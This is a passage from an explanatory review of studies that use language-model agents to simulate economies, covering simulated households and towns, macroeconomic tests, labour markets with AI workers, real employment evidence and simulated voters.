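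The agents matched people less well as individuals. Their overall rates of cooperation differed less from one agent to another, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people on the grid. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. On the grid, the estimated chance that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating was typically about 40 percentage points away from the human figure. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random cut this difference to about 26 points, perhaps because some of the volunteers had also played more or less at random.

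In an invented example, two groups of ten people play 100 rounds with the payoffs above, and everyone plays everyone else in their group. In the first group, four people always cooperate and six never do. In the second, everyone cooperates at random 40% of the time. Both groups have a cooperation rate of 40%.

In the first group, each cooperator meets three other cooperators per round and earns 21, while each defector meets four cooperators and earns 40. After 100 rounds, the cooperators have 2,100 each and the defectors 4,000. In the second group, everyone has roughly 3,170. Total earnings differ by only about 2%, but the first group has a lasting upper class, while the second has almost no inequality. A researcher who checked only the cooperation rate could not tell the groups apart. But if the four most cooperative players leave, cooperation drops to zero in the first group and stays around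 40% in the second.

### Getting the variation back

One remedy is to train models on records of what people chose. Horton and colleagues took a milder approach, fitting the proportions of personas in their mixtures to human data without changing the model itself. In 2025, Binz and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human behaviour, which means they continued the models' training on that data.

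*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, November 2026) takes a different approach. It uses decision models, which read a description of a situation and a list of options, and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Nobody had trained these models to imitate the people in the experiments, so any resemblance they found did not come from such training. The researchers propose that training as the next step.

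One study compared ten decision models and eight LLMs with human data from a spending survey, five classic economic games and a hiring experiment at a call centre. In the hiring experiment, applicants chose between a standard office job and the same work on other terms, such as working from home, at various wages. As the pay gap changes, the share of people who choose the home job changes gradually, because people value working from home differently. The LLMs tended to switch almost all at once. The four leading decision models followed the gradual human curve more closely than any LLM did.

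In the games, these four also matched the spread of human answers more closely than the LLMs did in 79 of 80 comparisons. The LLMs were better at giving the most typical answer, and on one test of typicality several of them scored higher than humans. The test compares one answer from the model with one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that always chooses A wins 40% of the time, while a randomly chosen person wins 24% of the time. A model can therefore score higher than people on this test without reproducing the variety in their answers.

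Decision models are also cheap. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona estimate that making decisions for 10,000 agents over 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with the cheapest leading decision model, and $400 to $600 with the more expensive LLMs they tested.

This is promising for large simulations, but it doesn't yet solve the problem of the two groups of ten. In the games, the researchers compared one probability distribution per model with the answers of many people. Drawing every player's choice from that distribution gives the right spread in a single round but no lasting differences between players, as with Chopra and colleagues' archetypes. The call-centre comparison also deliberately leaves out some human variation. About 25–30% of the applicants seemed to choose without paying attention, and the researchers removed the estimated effect of this before comparing them with the models, most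 of which were almost never inattentive.

### Which decisions match

Agents do best when a decision is simple and the aim is to predict which way people will lean. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge a shop that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. In the original survey, 82% of people called this unfair. Agents with left-wing personas always called the increase unfair, agents with right-wing personas were less critical, and both generally rated larger increases as less fair. The pattern largely survived rewording and translation into ten languages, so the model probably wasn't just repeating the original survey from its training data. But for about half of the combinations of politics and price, the model gave the same answer all 100 times.

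Like people, the models also preferred whatever option the experimenter described as the status quo, though GPT-4o's preference was much weaker than the others'. When Horton and colleagues imposed a minimum wage on simulated employers, the employers hired more experienced workers, as real employers had done. But the minimum wage often made the experienced and inexperienced applicants cost the same, and picking the experienced one then takes no insight into human psychology.

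Agents are worse at reproducing how much people differ, how people respond to what others just did, and how often people are careless or inconsistent. Whether agents speculate depends so much on the model, the prompt and the other traders that a match with human behavior in one market is little reason to expect a match in the next. Political and economic resistance depends heavily on the behavior that agents reproduce poorly. A strike needs a few unusual people to go first and many others to respond to them, so a simulation could match workers' average opinion of their employer and still mispredict a strike.

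## Does the whole economy behave like a human one?

Agents that don't make decisions the way people do could still produce a realistic economy if their errors cancel out, for example when one overspends and another underspends. To check, researchers usually simulate years of economic activity and look for patterns that economists have found in real data.

The two most common tests are whether the simulated economy reproduces the Phillips curve and Okun's law. The Phillips curve is the tendency for wages or prices to rise faster when unemployment is low. Okun's law is the tendency for output to grow more slowly, or shrink, when unemployment rises. Researchers summarise each pattern as a correlation between −1 and 1, which should be negative in both cases.

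### Passing the test

In *EconAgent*, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law. When they put hand-written decision rules from older models into the same economy, the Phillips curve correlation was positive instead of negative. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added firms, a longer memory and a running score of each agent's optimism about the economy. With GPT-4o mini making the decisions, the Phillips curve correlation was −0.522, and Okun's law also appeared.

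The papers disagree about which systems pass the two tests. Liu and colleagues report that EconAgent fails at least one, while Feng and colleagues, like EconAgent's creators, list it as passing both. Feng and colleagues also note that the real Phillips curve has a small slope and has flattened in recent decades, so a steeper simulated curve isn't necessarily more realistic. That leaves little to check beyond the sign of the correlation.

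### What a coin flip can reproduce

Even when a simulation gets the sign of the relationship between unemployment and output right, we may learn nothing about the agents. In EconAgent, each working household produces 168 units a month, so real output depends only on how many households work. Suppose 95 of the 100 households work each month in one year and 90 in the next. Unemployment rises from 5% to 10% and monthly output falls from 15,960 units to 15,120, whatever the households' reasons for not working.

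In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) rebuilt EconAgent's economy but replaced the decision to work with a coin flip, so households had a 50% chance of working each month regardless of prices or their savings. The Okun correlation was −0.998, stronger than EconAgent's. EconAgent's success on this test therefore comes from the simulation's accounting rather than its households' decisions. Itkin recommends first running a simulation with agents that have no behaviour and throwing out every pattern they produce. This takes little compute because it doesn't need a language model.

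The Phillips curve passes this check. EconAgent's wages respond to the gap between demand and the stock of goods, and the code has no direct link from unemployment to wages, so the curve depends on what households decide. Li and colleagues attributed the curve to households spending less when unemployment is high. Itkin tried three possible household habits and could reach their figure with only one, working more when prices are rising.

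The strength of the curve depends heavily on the prompt. Itkin collected thousands of answers from a DeepSeek model to EconAgent's prompts, fitted a small statistical model to them, and used that to run the economy. The correlation was −0.73 when the prompt asked DeepSeek to reason before answering, and −0.43 when it didn't. With no reasoning and more dramatic wording about inflation, it was +0.04, so the curve disappeared. The number of agents also affects the result. In one version, the correlation went from −0.34 with 20 agents to −0.61 with 500, because random differences between households average out in a larger group. We therefore can't use the gap between EconAgent's −0.619 and EconAI's −0.522 to judge which is more like a human economy.

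A further problem with EconAI is that its code includes a formula that lowers an agent's spending, and raises its willingness to work, whenever its optimism score is low. Liu and colleagues attribute their Phillips curve to households that cut spending when they fear unemployment, and they deny hard-coding this behavior. The language model supplies the pessimism, but the formula turns it into lower spending. Liu and colleagues report that unemployment became more volatile when they reran the simulation without the score, but they don't say whether the Phillips curve still appeared.

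Very different economies can also pass these tests. When *Shachi* reran EconAgent with different language models, every model produced both patterns, but the GPT-4.1 Nano economy had consistently higher unemployment and the GPT-4.1 economy grew much faster. Anyone using the simulation to study jobs would want to know which of these economies to trust, and can't learn that from the two curves.

### A town where every rupee is tracked

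A more demanding test is to change one thing and track where the money goes. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The map has 762 real businesses, whose menus list 3,981 items. Each agent has a wallet and a bank account, sees only what is within 80 metres, and chooses from 19 actions, such as starting a shift, buying food or inviting someone to talk. Some agents own businesses and can set prices and pay wages. Most runs use Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that the researchers ran on their own machines.

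Regmi and colleagues kept 91 of their 98 runs, which contain 2.44 million decisions. Money can enter the town only from tourists or the government, and the code records every payment. A second program then compared the change in each agent's balance with the sum of its transactions, and the two matched in every run. This accounting is much stricter than EconAgent's.

The main experiment compares runs with few tourists and runs with twelve times as many, each lasting two simulated weeks.

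| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by tourists (rupees) | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.94 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per business with sales (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Revenue is the number of businesses with sales times the average revenue of each, so its growth splits into two factors:

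1.50 × 3.07 ≈ 4.6

With many tourists, 50% more businesses were trading than with few, and each took in about three times as much. Wages differed by only 3%, which is well within what chance could produce. Owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of menu items in either case.

Residents' spending, which is total revenue minus tourists' spending, was about 202,000 rupees with few tourists and 203,000 with many. Almost all the extra revenue therefore came from tourists, and businesses kept it. Wages' share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%.

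This result has a mundane cause, though it could be reported as an alarming finding about what happens to workers when AI runs a town. Owners tried to set a price about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions by all the agents. In a real boom, a busy café runs short of staff and has to pay more to get them. Nothing in this town seems to have put that pressure on owners, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus are sticky partly by design. They also suggest an obvious experiment that they didn't run, reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out. If adding one sentence to the prompt restored the link between revenue and pay, that would suggest the original result was mostly caused by the prompt.

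### Windfalls that nobody spends

The researchers also tested giving money directly to residents. In nine runs, they gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents and compared them with the other 80. When the runs ended thirteen days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. A separate count of purchases gave nearly the same result, with recipients buying 2,096 rupees' worth of goods on average and the others 1,896. The extra 200 rupees is 4% of the grant and could easily be due to chance.

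A household's marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra unit of income that it spends. For these agents it was 3 to 4%, whereas Regmi and colleagues put the usual range for human households at 20 to 50%. Economists usually measure human spending over months, so it is harsh to judge the agents on thirteen days. Still, the money left in their accounts was falling only slowly.

This matters because one person's spending is another person's income. If people spend a share c of whatever they receive, then 100 rupees of new spending leads to 100c more, then 100c² more, and so on. The total is 100 times

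1 + c + c² + … = 1 / (1 − c)

With c = 0.04, the multiplier is 1.04, so the first 100 rupees leads to only about 4 more. With c between 0.2 and 0.5, the multiplier is between 1.25 and 2, so the first 100 rupees leads to another 25 to 100. This simple formula ignores taxes and purchases from outside the town, but the difference is large enough that it would remain after accounting for them.

The gradual disempowerment argument relies on the same chain in reverse, from lost wages to lower spending. If the simulated residents respond as weakly to a lost wage as to a windfall, their spending will barely change, and the simulation will understate the shift.

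The agents' purchases still came to about three quarters of their wages in both sets of runs. They seem to buy what they need and save the rest, however much money they have. One reason may be that they have little else to buy. The only purchasing action the paper names is buying food, and having 5,000 spare rupees doesn't increase how much food anyone needs. A person with that money might also repair the roof, visit a cousin or pay off a debt.

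Regmi and colleagues introduce the study as a question about putting AI agents into economic roles, but then compare the agents with human households. The agents' saving is an error only if they are meant to stand in for humans; if they are participants in their own right, it is how Qwen handles money in this town.

### Two weeks or six months

Most of the town's runs cover two weeks, about as long as the similar town simulations that Regmi and colleagues use for comparison. The agents' wealth ranking hardly changes in that time. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every agent keeps its place, and extended a few runs to see whether the ranking stayed stable.

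| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation, start to end | Agents who changed wealth fifth | Share of wealth held by richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 51.2% |

How long a simulation runs can change what researchers conclude about who ends up in control. In this economy, the agents' positions in the wealth distribution appeared fixed after two weeks, but by twelve weeks nearly half had moved to a different fifth, and wealth had become slightly more equal.

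Extrapolating from the short runs doesn't work well either. If the ranks kept reshuffling at the rate of the first two weeks, the correlation would fall to roughly 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. The actual figures are higher, so the reshuffling seems to slow down. But there is only one 26-week run, and another might have given a different result. The researchers had planned 30 runs for each main condition but completed nine.

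Simulated time is also a poor measure of how much happens in a simulation. EconAgent covers 20 years, but each household makes only 240 monthly decisions. The 26-week town run has 4,368 hourly steps.

Regmi and colleagues then changed parts of the set-up one at a time. Replacing Qwen with another open model, gpt-oss-20b, changed every outcome they compared. Median wealth fell by 23%, the Gini coefficient rose by about 6%, and agents moved between fifths of the wealth distribution 62% more often. Failed economic actions also more than doubled, so some of the difference may come from gpt-oss-20b's difficulty using the controls rather than from different preferences about money. A later section covers how far model choice threatens these simulations in general.

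Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. This is surprising, since removing EconAgent's quarterly reflections disrupted inflation, and removing EconAI's memory made unemployment swing sharply. But the evidence is weak because the comparison used only six pairs of runs. With so few, the statistical test can detect an effect only if all six pairs move in the same direction.

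Invitations to talk failed 94 to 97% of the time, mostly because the platform limits how many conversations an agent can be in. Agents tried to accept an invitation 1,413 times and failed every time. Workers who can hardly hold a conversation won't organise to demand higher pay, so the flat wages aren't evidence that AI-run businesses can prevent such demands.

### Comparing simulated households with real records

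No real town has had the same shocks as the simulated one, so its results can only be compared with a range of human results from other studies. A more direct check is to give models real households' circumstances and compare their answers with what those households did or said. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 language models and six large American surveys. Its simplest baseline predicts that each household will repeat its last answer. The best language model, Claude Fable 5.1, beat this baseline by 12.2% on numerical questions. A conventional statistical model trained separately for each question beat the baseline by 19%.

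Households were asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or give away. The median answer was 5%, but Fable 5.1 and two OpenAI models predicted 30 to 40%. So language models can overestimate spending, which is the opposite of the error made by the town's savers.

The median of 5% is close to the town's 4%, but the multiplier depends on the average, which can be much higher. If 60 of every 100 households would spend 5% of the extra money and the other 40 would spend 60%, the median would be 5% and the average 27%. A town where everybody spends 4% has none of the high-spending households that keep money circulating.

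The models also predicted too little change in people's working lives. In one sample of unemployed workers, half were still unemployed a month later, but the three leading models predicted that 94 to 100% would be. In a simulated labour market built on those predictions, almost everyone who lost a job would stay unemployed.

Excessive saving also appears in *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 1,060 urban Chinese households around an income tax cut in October 2018 and compared the results with their recorded spending. Its best model, a version of Qwen trained on survey answers, predicted each household's annual spending 2.1% more accurately than carrying the earlier figure forward. But its average prediction was 79,746 yuan, while the households actually spent an average of 99,301. The simulation covered only four months, with the other eight taken from earlier records,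 so underspending in those four months made the annual figure 20% too low. The tax cut gave households about 221 yuan more, but the simulated households responded by spending 904 yuan less, which would lead a government using this model to conclude that tax cuts reduce spending.

### Forecasting consumer confidence

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulation called ConsumerSim against the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index, month by month. ConsumerSim creates simulated households from survey records, gives them economic data and news, and asks whether this information would change their view of the economy. Each household starts with the prevailing opinion and changes its mind only if something seems important to it. ConsumerSim then combines the answers into an estimate of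 the index.

The table gives the average error in index points. The no-change forecast repeats last month's index, and Auto ARIMA is a standard method that extrapolates from the index's past values.

| Forecast | July 2014 to September 2026 | January 2023 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ConsumerSim | 2.94 | 3.33 |
| Auto ARIMA | 3.13 | 3.34 |
| No change | 3.26 | 3.57 |

ConsumerSim performs best, but the second column is the fairer test because Lin and colleagues tuned the system on the years before 2023. In that column, ConsumerSim beats the no-change forecast by about 7% and Auto ARIMA by 0.01 points.

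The ConsumerSim paper emphasises the simulation's performance in sudden shocks, where forecasts from past trends do badly. Across the ten largest monthly moves in the index, ConsumerSim captured 46% of the change, while the best statistical methods captured at most 8%. In April 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, its error was 5.1 points, against 16.7 for the best rival. But ConsumerSim had the smallest error in all six of the months before 2023 and in only one of the four later months. In January 2024, the index rose by 9.3 points and ConsumerSim missed by 8.9.

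The tuning may explain part of this, and what the language model memorized in training may explain more. Lin and colleagues checked whether the model was recalling old index values, and found that its advantage over the no-change forecast was largest in months whose value it couldn't recall. That check is useful, but a model that can't recall the index for April 2020 could still use what it learned in training about how frightened people were that month.

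A simulation can also predict an overall index accurately while getting the groups within it wrong. When Lin and colleagues removed the households' identities and economic circumstances, the error in the overall index barely changed, but the simulation mostly lost its ability to predict which groups had become more or less confident, with the average correlation falling from 0.34 to 0.09. Researchers studying power need to know which groups are losing ground, and in this case an accurate forecast of the overall index would not have revealed that the simulation was poor at identifying them.

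Their most convincing test avoids the memory problem because it covers a period after the model's training data ended. They registered the analysis in advance and surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026. The simulation used only the first survey and later public news to predict how the gaps between groups would change, such as those between Democrats and Republicans or between people with and without shares. The predictions covered eight weeks that included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices. Across 14 such comparisons, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.77 without the three that involved political parties.

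For individuals, the correlation was only 0.089 after allowing for where each person started, which is slightly better than chance. Individual changes were hard to predict even with a conventional model that the researchers trained on the actual outcomes. Its correlation was 0.034 with the same background information, and 0.168 once they added psychological traits and financial vulnerability.

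## What happens when AI workers enter a simulated labour market?

The simulated economies described so far had no AI workers competing with people for jobs. Two papers from 2026 add AI to the labour market. In the first, AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. This simulation contains no language model, but it is built so that one could be added later. In the second, a language model decides how workers react as AI spreads through their occupations.

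### Applying for the same jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) starts from the search-and-matching theory of Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides. According to the theory, unemployed people and unfilled jobs exist at the same time because workers and employers need time to find each other.

Fofanah's market has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. Every period has the same steps:

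1. New AI workers arrive, and some existing jobs end.
2. Each firm opens another position if it expects to profit from filling it, and closes one after six periods of persistent unfilled openings.
3. Unemployed people and unplaced AI workers apply.
4. Firms screen the applicants and hire the cheapest adequate one for each opening.
5. Firms dismiss a person if an adequate AI worker is available and the saving covers the cost of the dismissal.

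People find openings slowly. The number of applications they make in a period is

0.6 × √(unemployed people × openings)

so 100 unemployed people facing 25 openings send only 30 applications between them. Each unplaced AI worker applies to five firms every period, and the supply of AI workers never runs out. If a person and an AI worker cost the same, the firm hires the person.

A firm dismisses a person if an AI worker would save more than the firing cost over 12 periods. The human wage is set at 1 per period, and the standard firing cost is 2. An AI worker that costs 0.7 per period saves 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so the firm dismisses the person. One that costs 0.9 saves only 1.2, so the firm keeps the person.

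The people and AI workers both follow written rules like these. Fofanah says the experiments made no calls to a language model. The AI workers therefore aren't LLM agents, and the results can't show how real AI systems would behave in a job market.

Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI workers and 30 times without. When AI workers cost 70% of the human wage, they raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, or about 12 of the 300 people. By the end, AI workers held about a third of all jobs. Firms dismissed about 22 people per run, but 94% of them later found work again. To separate the effect of layoffs from that of reduced hiring, Fofanah raised the firing cost until dismissals stopped. Even then, 5 fewer people had jobs, because AI workers filled openings that people would otherwise have filled. Dismissals account for the other 7 of the 12.

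Unemployment in the simulation was about 32% with AI workers, which implies an unusually high rate of about 28% without them. Firms offered an average of 250 positions to 300 people, so there weren't enough jobs for everyone. In a market short of workers, AI might instead mostly fill openings that nobody else wanted.

### Why cheaper AI displaced fewer people

One might expect people to lose more jobs as AI gets cheaper. In this model they lose fewer.

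| Cost of an AI worker, as a share of the human wage | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | People dismissed per run | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 0 | 277 |

The reason is that cheap labour makes it worthwhile to produce more. To sell more, a firm has to cut its price, so each extra position brings in less money than the one before. In the model, position number n brings in

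1.2 × (8 / n)^(1/ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With ε at its standard value of 2, a firm's twelfth position brings in 0.98. The firm would lose money by filling it with a person who costs 1, but an AI worker at 0.7 would make it a profit of 0.28. So when AI is cheap, firms open more positions. AI workers take many of these, which leaves fewer of them waiting to replace existing staff, and people get some of the new positions too.

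Two of Fofanah's experiments isolate this effect because neither involved layoffs. When AI cost 70% of the wage and a high firing cost prevented layoffs, 5 fewer people had jobs. When AI cost 90% of the wage, which made layoffs unprofitable, 22 fewer people had jobs.

AI workers displace people even when they cost the same and people win every tie, because they reach the openings first. At equal cost, unemployment rose by 8.5 points even when Fofanah cut their applications from five per period to one. But Fofanah assumes an endless supply of tireless AI applicants, which is generous when they cost as much as people. Fofanah also treats buying AI software as the same thing as hiring an AI worker, though a real firm can buy software without having a vacancy, and one subscription might do part of the work of a whole department.

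The table also stops at 70% of the wage, so it doesn't show what happens if AI costs 10%, as it might in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Demand elasticity matters even more than price. With AI at 70% of the wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 points when ε was 1.5, by 0.7 when it was 4, and by a statistically undetectable 0.3 when it was 8. At ε = 8, the twelfth position brings in 1.14, enough to pay a person. In the real economy, most people would probably still file only one tax return a year if the price halved, but cheaper custom software might attract many new buyers. AI workers ended up with about a third of the jobs at every elasticity. When Fofanah stopped firms from adding or removing positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points.

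The same AI workers can cause almost no unemployment or catastrophic unemployment, depending on what the modeller assumes about customers. Customers and workers are also separate groups in the model, so the demand curve doesn't shift when people lose their wages. This leaves out the step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument where lost wages lead to lost sales. Wages are fixed too, so nobody can keep a job by accepting lower pay.

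### Retrain, move, resist or leave

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite choices in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, which simulates 1,000 workers and no firms. They drew the workers' ages, occupations and wages mostly from official Chinese statistics, and sorted jobs into routine, manual, cognitive and managerial work with low, medium or high exposure to AI.

Each round represents a year. The prompt gives a worker's age group, occupation, salary and a short description of how AI is affecting the job. For highly exposed workers, the description includes the sentence "Your job is being rapidly replaced by AI", along with statements that colleagues keep getting laid off and that the worker feels anxious every day. The language model, GLM-4-Flash in the main runs, answers with one word. An employed worker can upgrade their skills, migrate to another occupation, resist by staying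 put, or exit. An unemployed worker can look for a job or not.

Rules in the code then determine what happens. A successful upgrade raises the worker's wage by 21%, and a failed one costs 5% of a year's pay. Resisting in a highly exposed job cuts the wage by 25%. Each year, 3% of workers also lose their jobs to layoffs.

Over five years, the average wage of the best-paid tenth rose from 247,000 yuan to 379,000, while that of the worst-paid tenth rose from 47,000 to 50,000. The ratio between the two averages grew from 5.27 to 7.66, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.325 to 0.388.

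Part of this comes from how the simulation applies the 21% raise. Hu and colleagues took the figure from earlier research, which found that workers with AI skills earned about 21% more than average. That is a difference between two groups at one time, but in the simulation a worker can earn the raise repeatedly. The 1,000 workers completed 1,673 successful upgrades in five years, so some must have upgraded more than once. Three upgrades raise a wage by 77%. The gap still widened, though by less, when Hu and colleagues removed the raise.

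Another result looks like the language model's doing but may owe more to the code. The number of workers in highly exposed jobs fell from 180 to 1, and Hu and colleagues cite the shift between exposure levels as evidence that a language model is more flexible than written rules. But they also describe a rule that gives these workers a 54% chance of migrating or exiting and a 46% chance of staying. If the code applied that rule every year and nobody new entered, the number left after five years would be

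180 × 0.46⁵ ≈ 4

with no language model involved.

Because this simulation has no firms, the number of managers could grow from 97 to 139 without any employer wanting more of them. Total employment barely changed, falling from 935 to 926. The simulation can't show a shortage of jobs because workers don't need anyone to offer them one, and Fofanah's can't show falling wages because its wages are fixed. We therefore can't use either to find out whether AI will mainly reduce employment or pay.

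Hu and colleagues also tested a training subsidy of 3,000 yuan for workers earning under 80,000. Between 93% and 97% of eligible workers accepted it each year, which suggests that the model tends to accept training when the prompt offers it. Attempts to upgrade rose by 547 over the five years, but successes rose by only 134. The wage ratio grew somewhat less than before, and the Gini coefficient didn't clearly fall.

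### Does the language model add anything?

The obvious way to test whether the language model affects the results is to replace it with a simple written rule and leave everything else alone. Fofanah's simulation has no language model to replace. Hu and colleagues replaced the model's decisions with random ones, with and without AI shocks, but didn't try a written rule. The figures below are average wage ratios after five years, from 30 simulations.

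| Who decides | With AI shocks | Without AI shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| Random choice | 5.68 | 5.77 |

AI shocks widened the gap by about 0.9 when the language model made the workers' decisions, but had no clear effect when workers chose at random. This counts in the simulation's favour because the result depends on the workers' decisions, unlike EconAgent's Okun's law, which Itkin reproduced with coin flips.

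However, the gap grew under the language model even without AI. If these runs also started from a ratio of about 5.27, more than half of the increase was unrelated to AI shocks.

Random choice is also a very weak baseline, because an employed worker who picks among four actions at random quits a quarter of the time. A rule such as "upgrade if your job is exposed to AI, otherwise stay" would be a fairer comparison. If that rule also produced a ratio of about 7.3, the simulation would not need a language model to get this result. It would also help to rerun the simulation with the same facts in the prompt but without the anxious wording, since the model may be reacting mostly to the tone.

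The choice of language model affected the ratio more than the introduction of AI workers did. In single runs from the same starting population, the ratio reached 8.78 with Qwen3, 9.49 with Llama 3.1 and 9.82 with DeepSeek-V4. It rose with all four models, so the direction seems fairly robust, but the gap of about 2.2 between GLM-4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 is more than twice the effect of AI workers shown in the table.

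### What has happened to real workers so far

Early evidence was fairly encouraging. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared American occupations up to August 2025. In occupations more exposed to large language models, weekly earnings rose by an estimated $89 in 2010 prices after ChatGPT's release, and unemployment hardly changed.

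Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) update their study of millions of American payroll records to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They find no economy-wide displacement, but the gap for young workers has widened. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed ones has grown by about 10%. Employment in the highly exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and base pay has changed little.

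This doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers are unemployed, because a graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap without being out of work. That may help explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

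Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. In the abstract of their full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Other research is mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites one study that links exposure to AI with higher employment in a sector and another that finds less hiring of people early in their careers.

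The evidence for a hiring slowdown is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people there take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations, but so have contract terminations. It also finds no significant difference in total employment at firms that use AI intensively.

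*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that put American white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, again because of slower hiring. The report's researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain some of the shortfall. The wider labour market is still growing and added 165,000 jobs in October, as PBS News reported in *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report...* (2026).

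Studies disagree on even the direction of AI's effect on wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Chen and colleagues found that earnings rose, although both teams measured exposure using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. The Apollo result resembles the widening pay gap in Hu and colleagues' simulation, but it comes from a different country, and the simulated low earners fell behind mostly because others got raises.

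Fofanah's model does better on hiring. When AI workers cost 90% or more of the human wage, all the displacement comes through reduced hiring and none through layoffs, much as in the real data. But the model also produces this pattern at 70% if the firing cost is high enough, and real employers may have many reasons to keep people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, while sceptics say that employers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. Fairlie and Wu note that firms facing new technology may cut hiring before they lay anyone off. Reproducing slower hiring is therefore a fairly easy test for a model. Fofanah's simulated people also differ in skill but have no age or work experience, so the model can't reproduce the most striking fact in the payroll data,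 which is that young workers are falling behind while experienced workers are not.

### A complement to other methods

*Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (Lee, 2026) reviews methods for forecasting how AI will affect work. Lee argues that simulations with LLM agents can represent many kinds of workers and firms, as in the simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers, and can place them in conditions that no data cover yet. Lee also warns that the agents may reflect the quirks of the language model more than the population being studied, and that results will probably depend on how researchers write the prompts and personas. For now, Lee considers such simulations "a complement to existing methods rather than a replacement", useful for generating hypotheses and stress-testing them.

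That warning seems right, since Hu and colleagues got four different wage ratios from four language models. But Lee also points out that the numerical predictions of older structural labour-market models, which include search and matching models, can be highly sensitive to assumptions. Fofanah's range from 0.3 to 23.7 points is an example.

Fofanah's model suggests a hypothesis that economists could test on real payrolls. If the model is right about demand, workers exposed to AI should keep their jobs more often in industries where lower prices bring in many new customers than in industries where they don't.

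## Can the agents reproduce voters, parties and governments?

Workers who lose their jobs to AI would still have votes, so a simulation of a power shift needs believable voters and a government for them to elect. Simulated voters are easier to check than simulated governments, because each new real election provides results to compare them with.

### Polling people who don't exist

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took the answers of thousands of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and turned each person's answers into a short first-person backstory. The backstories covered traits such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then added the words "In 2016, I voted for" and had GPT-3 complete the sentence. If GPT-3 gave the Republican a probability above 50%, they counted a Republican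 vote.

GPT-3 estimated support for Mitt Romney in 2012 at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% in the survey, and support for Donald Trump in 2016 at 43.2%, compared with 47.7%. For the 2020 election, which took place after its training data ended, it estimated Trump's support at 47.2%, compared with 41.2% in the survey. Between 85% and 89% of the individual votes it predicted matched those in the survey.

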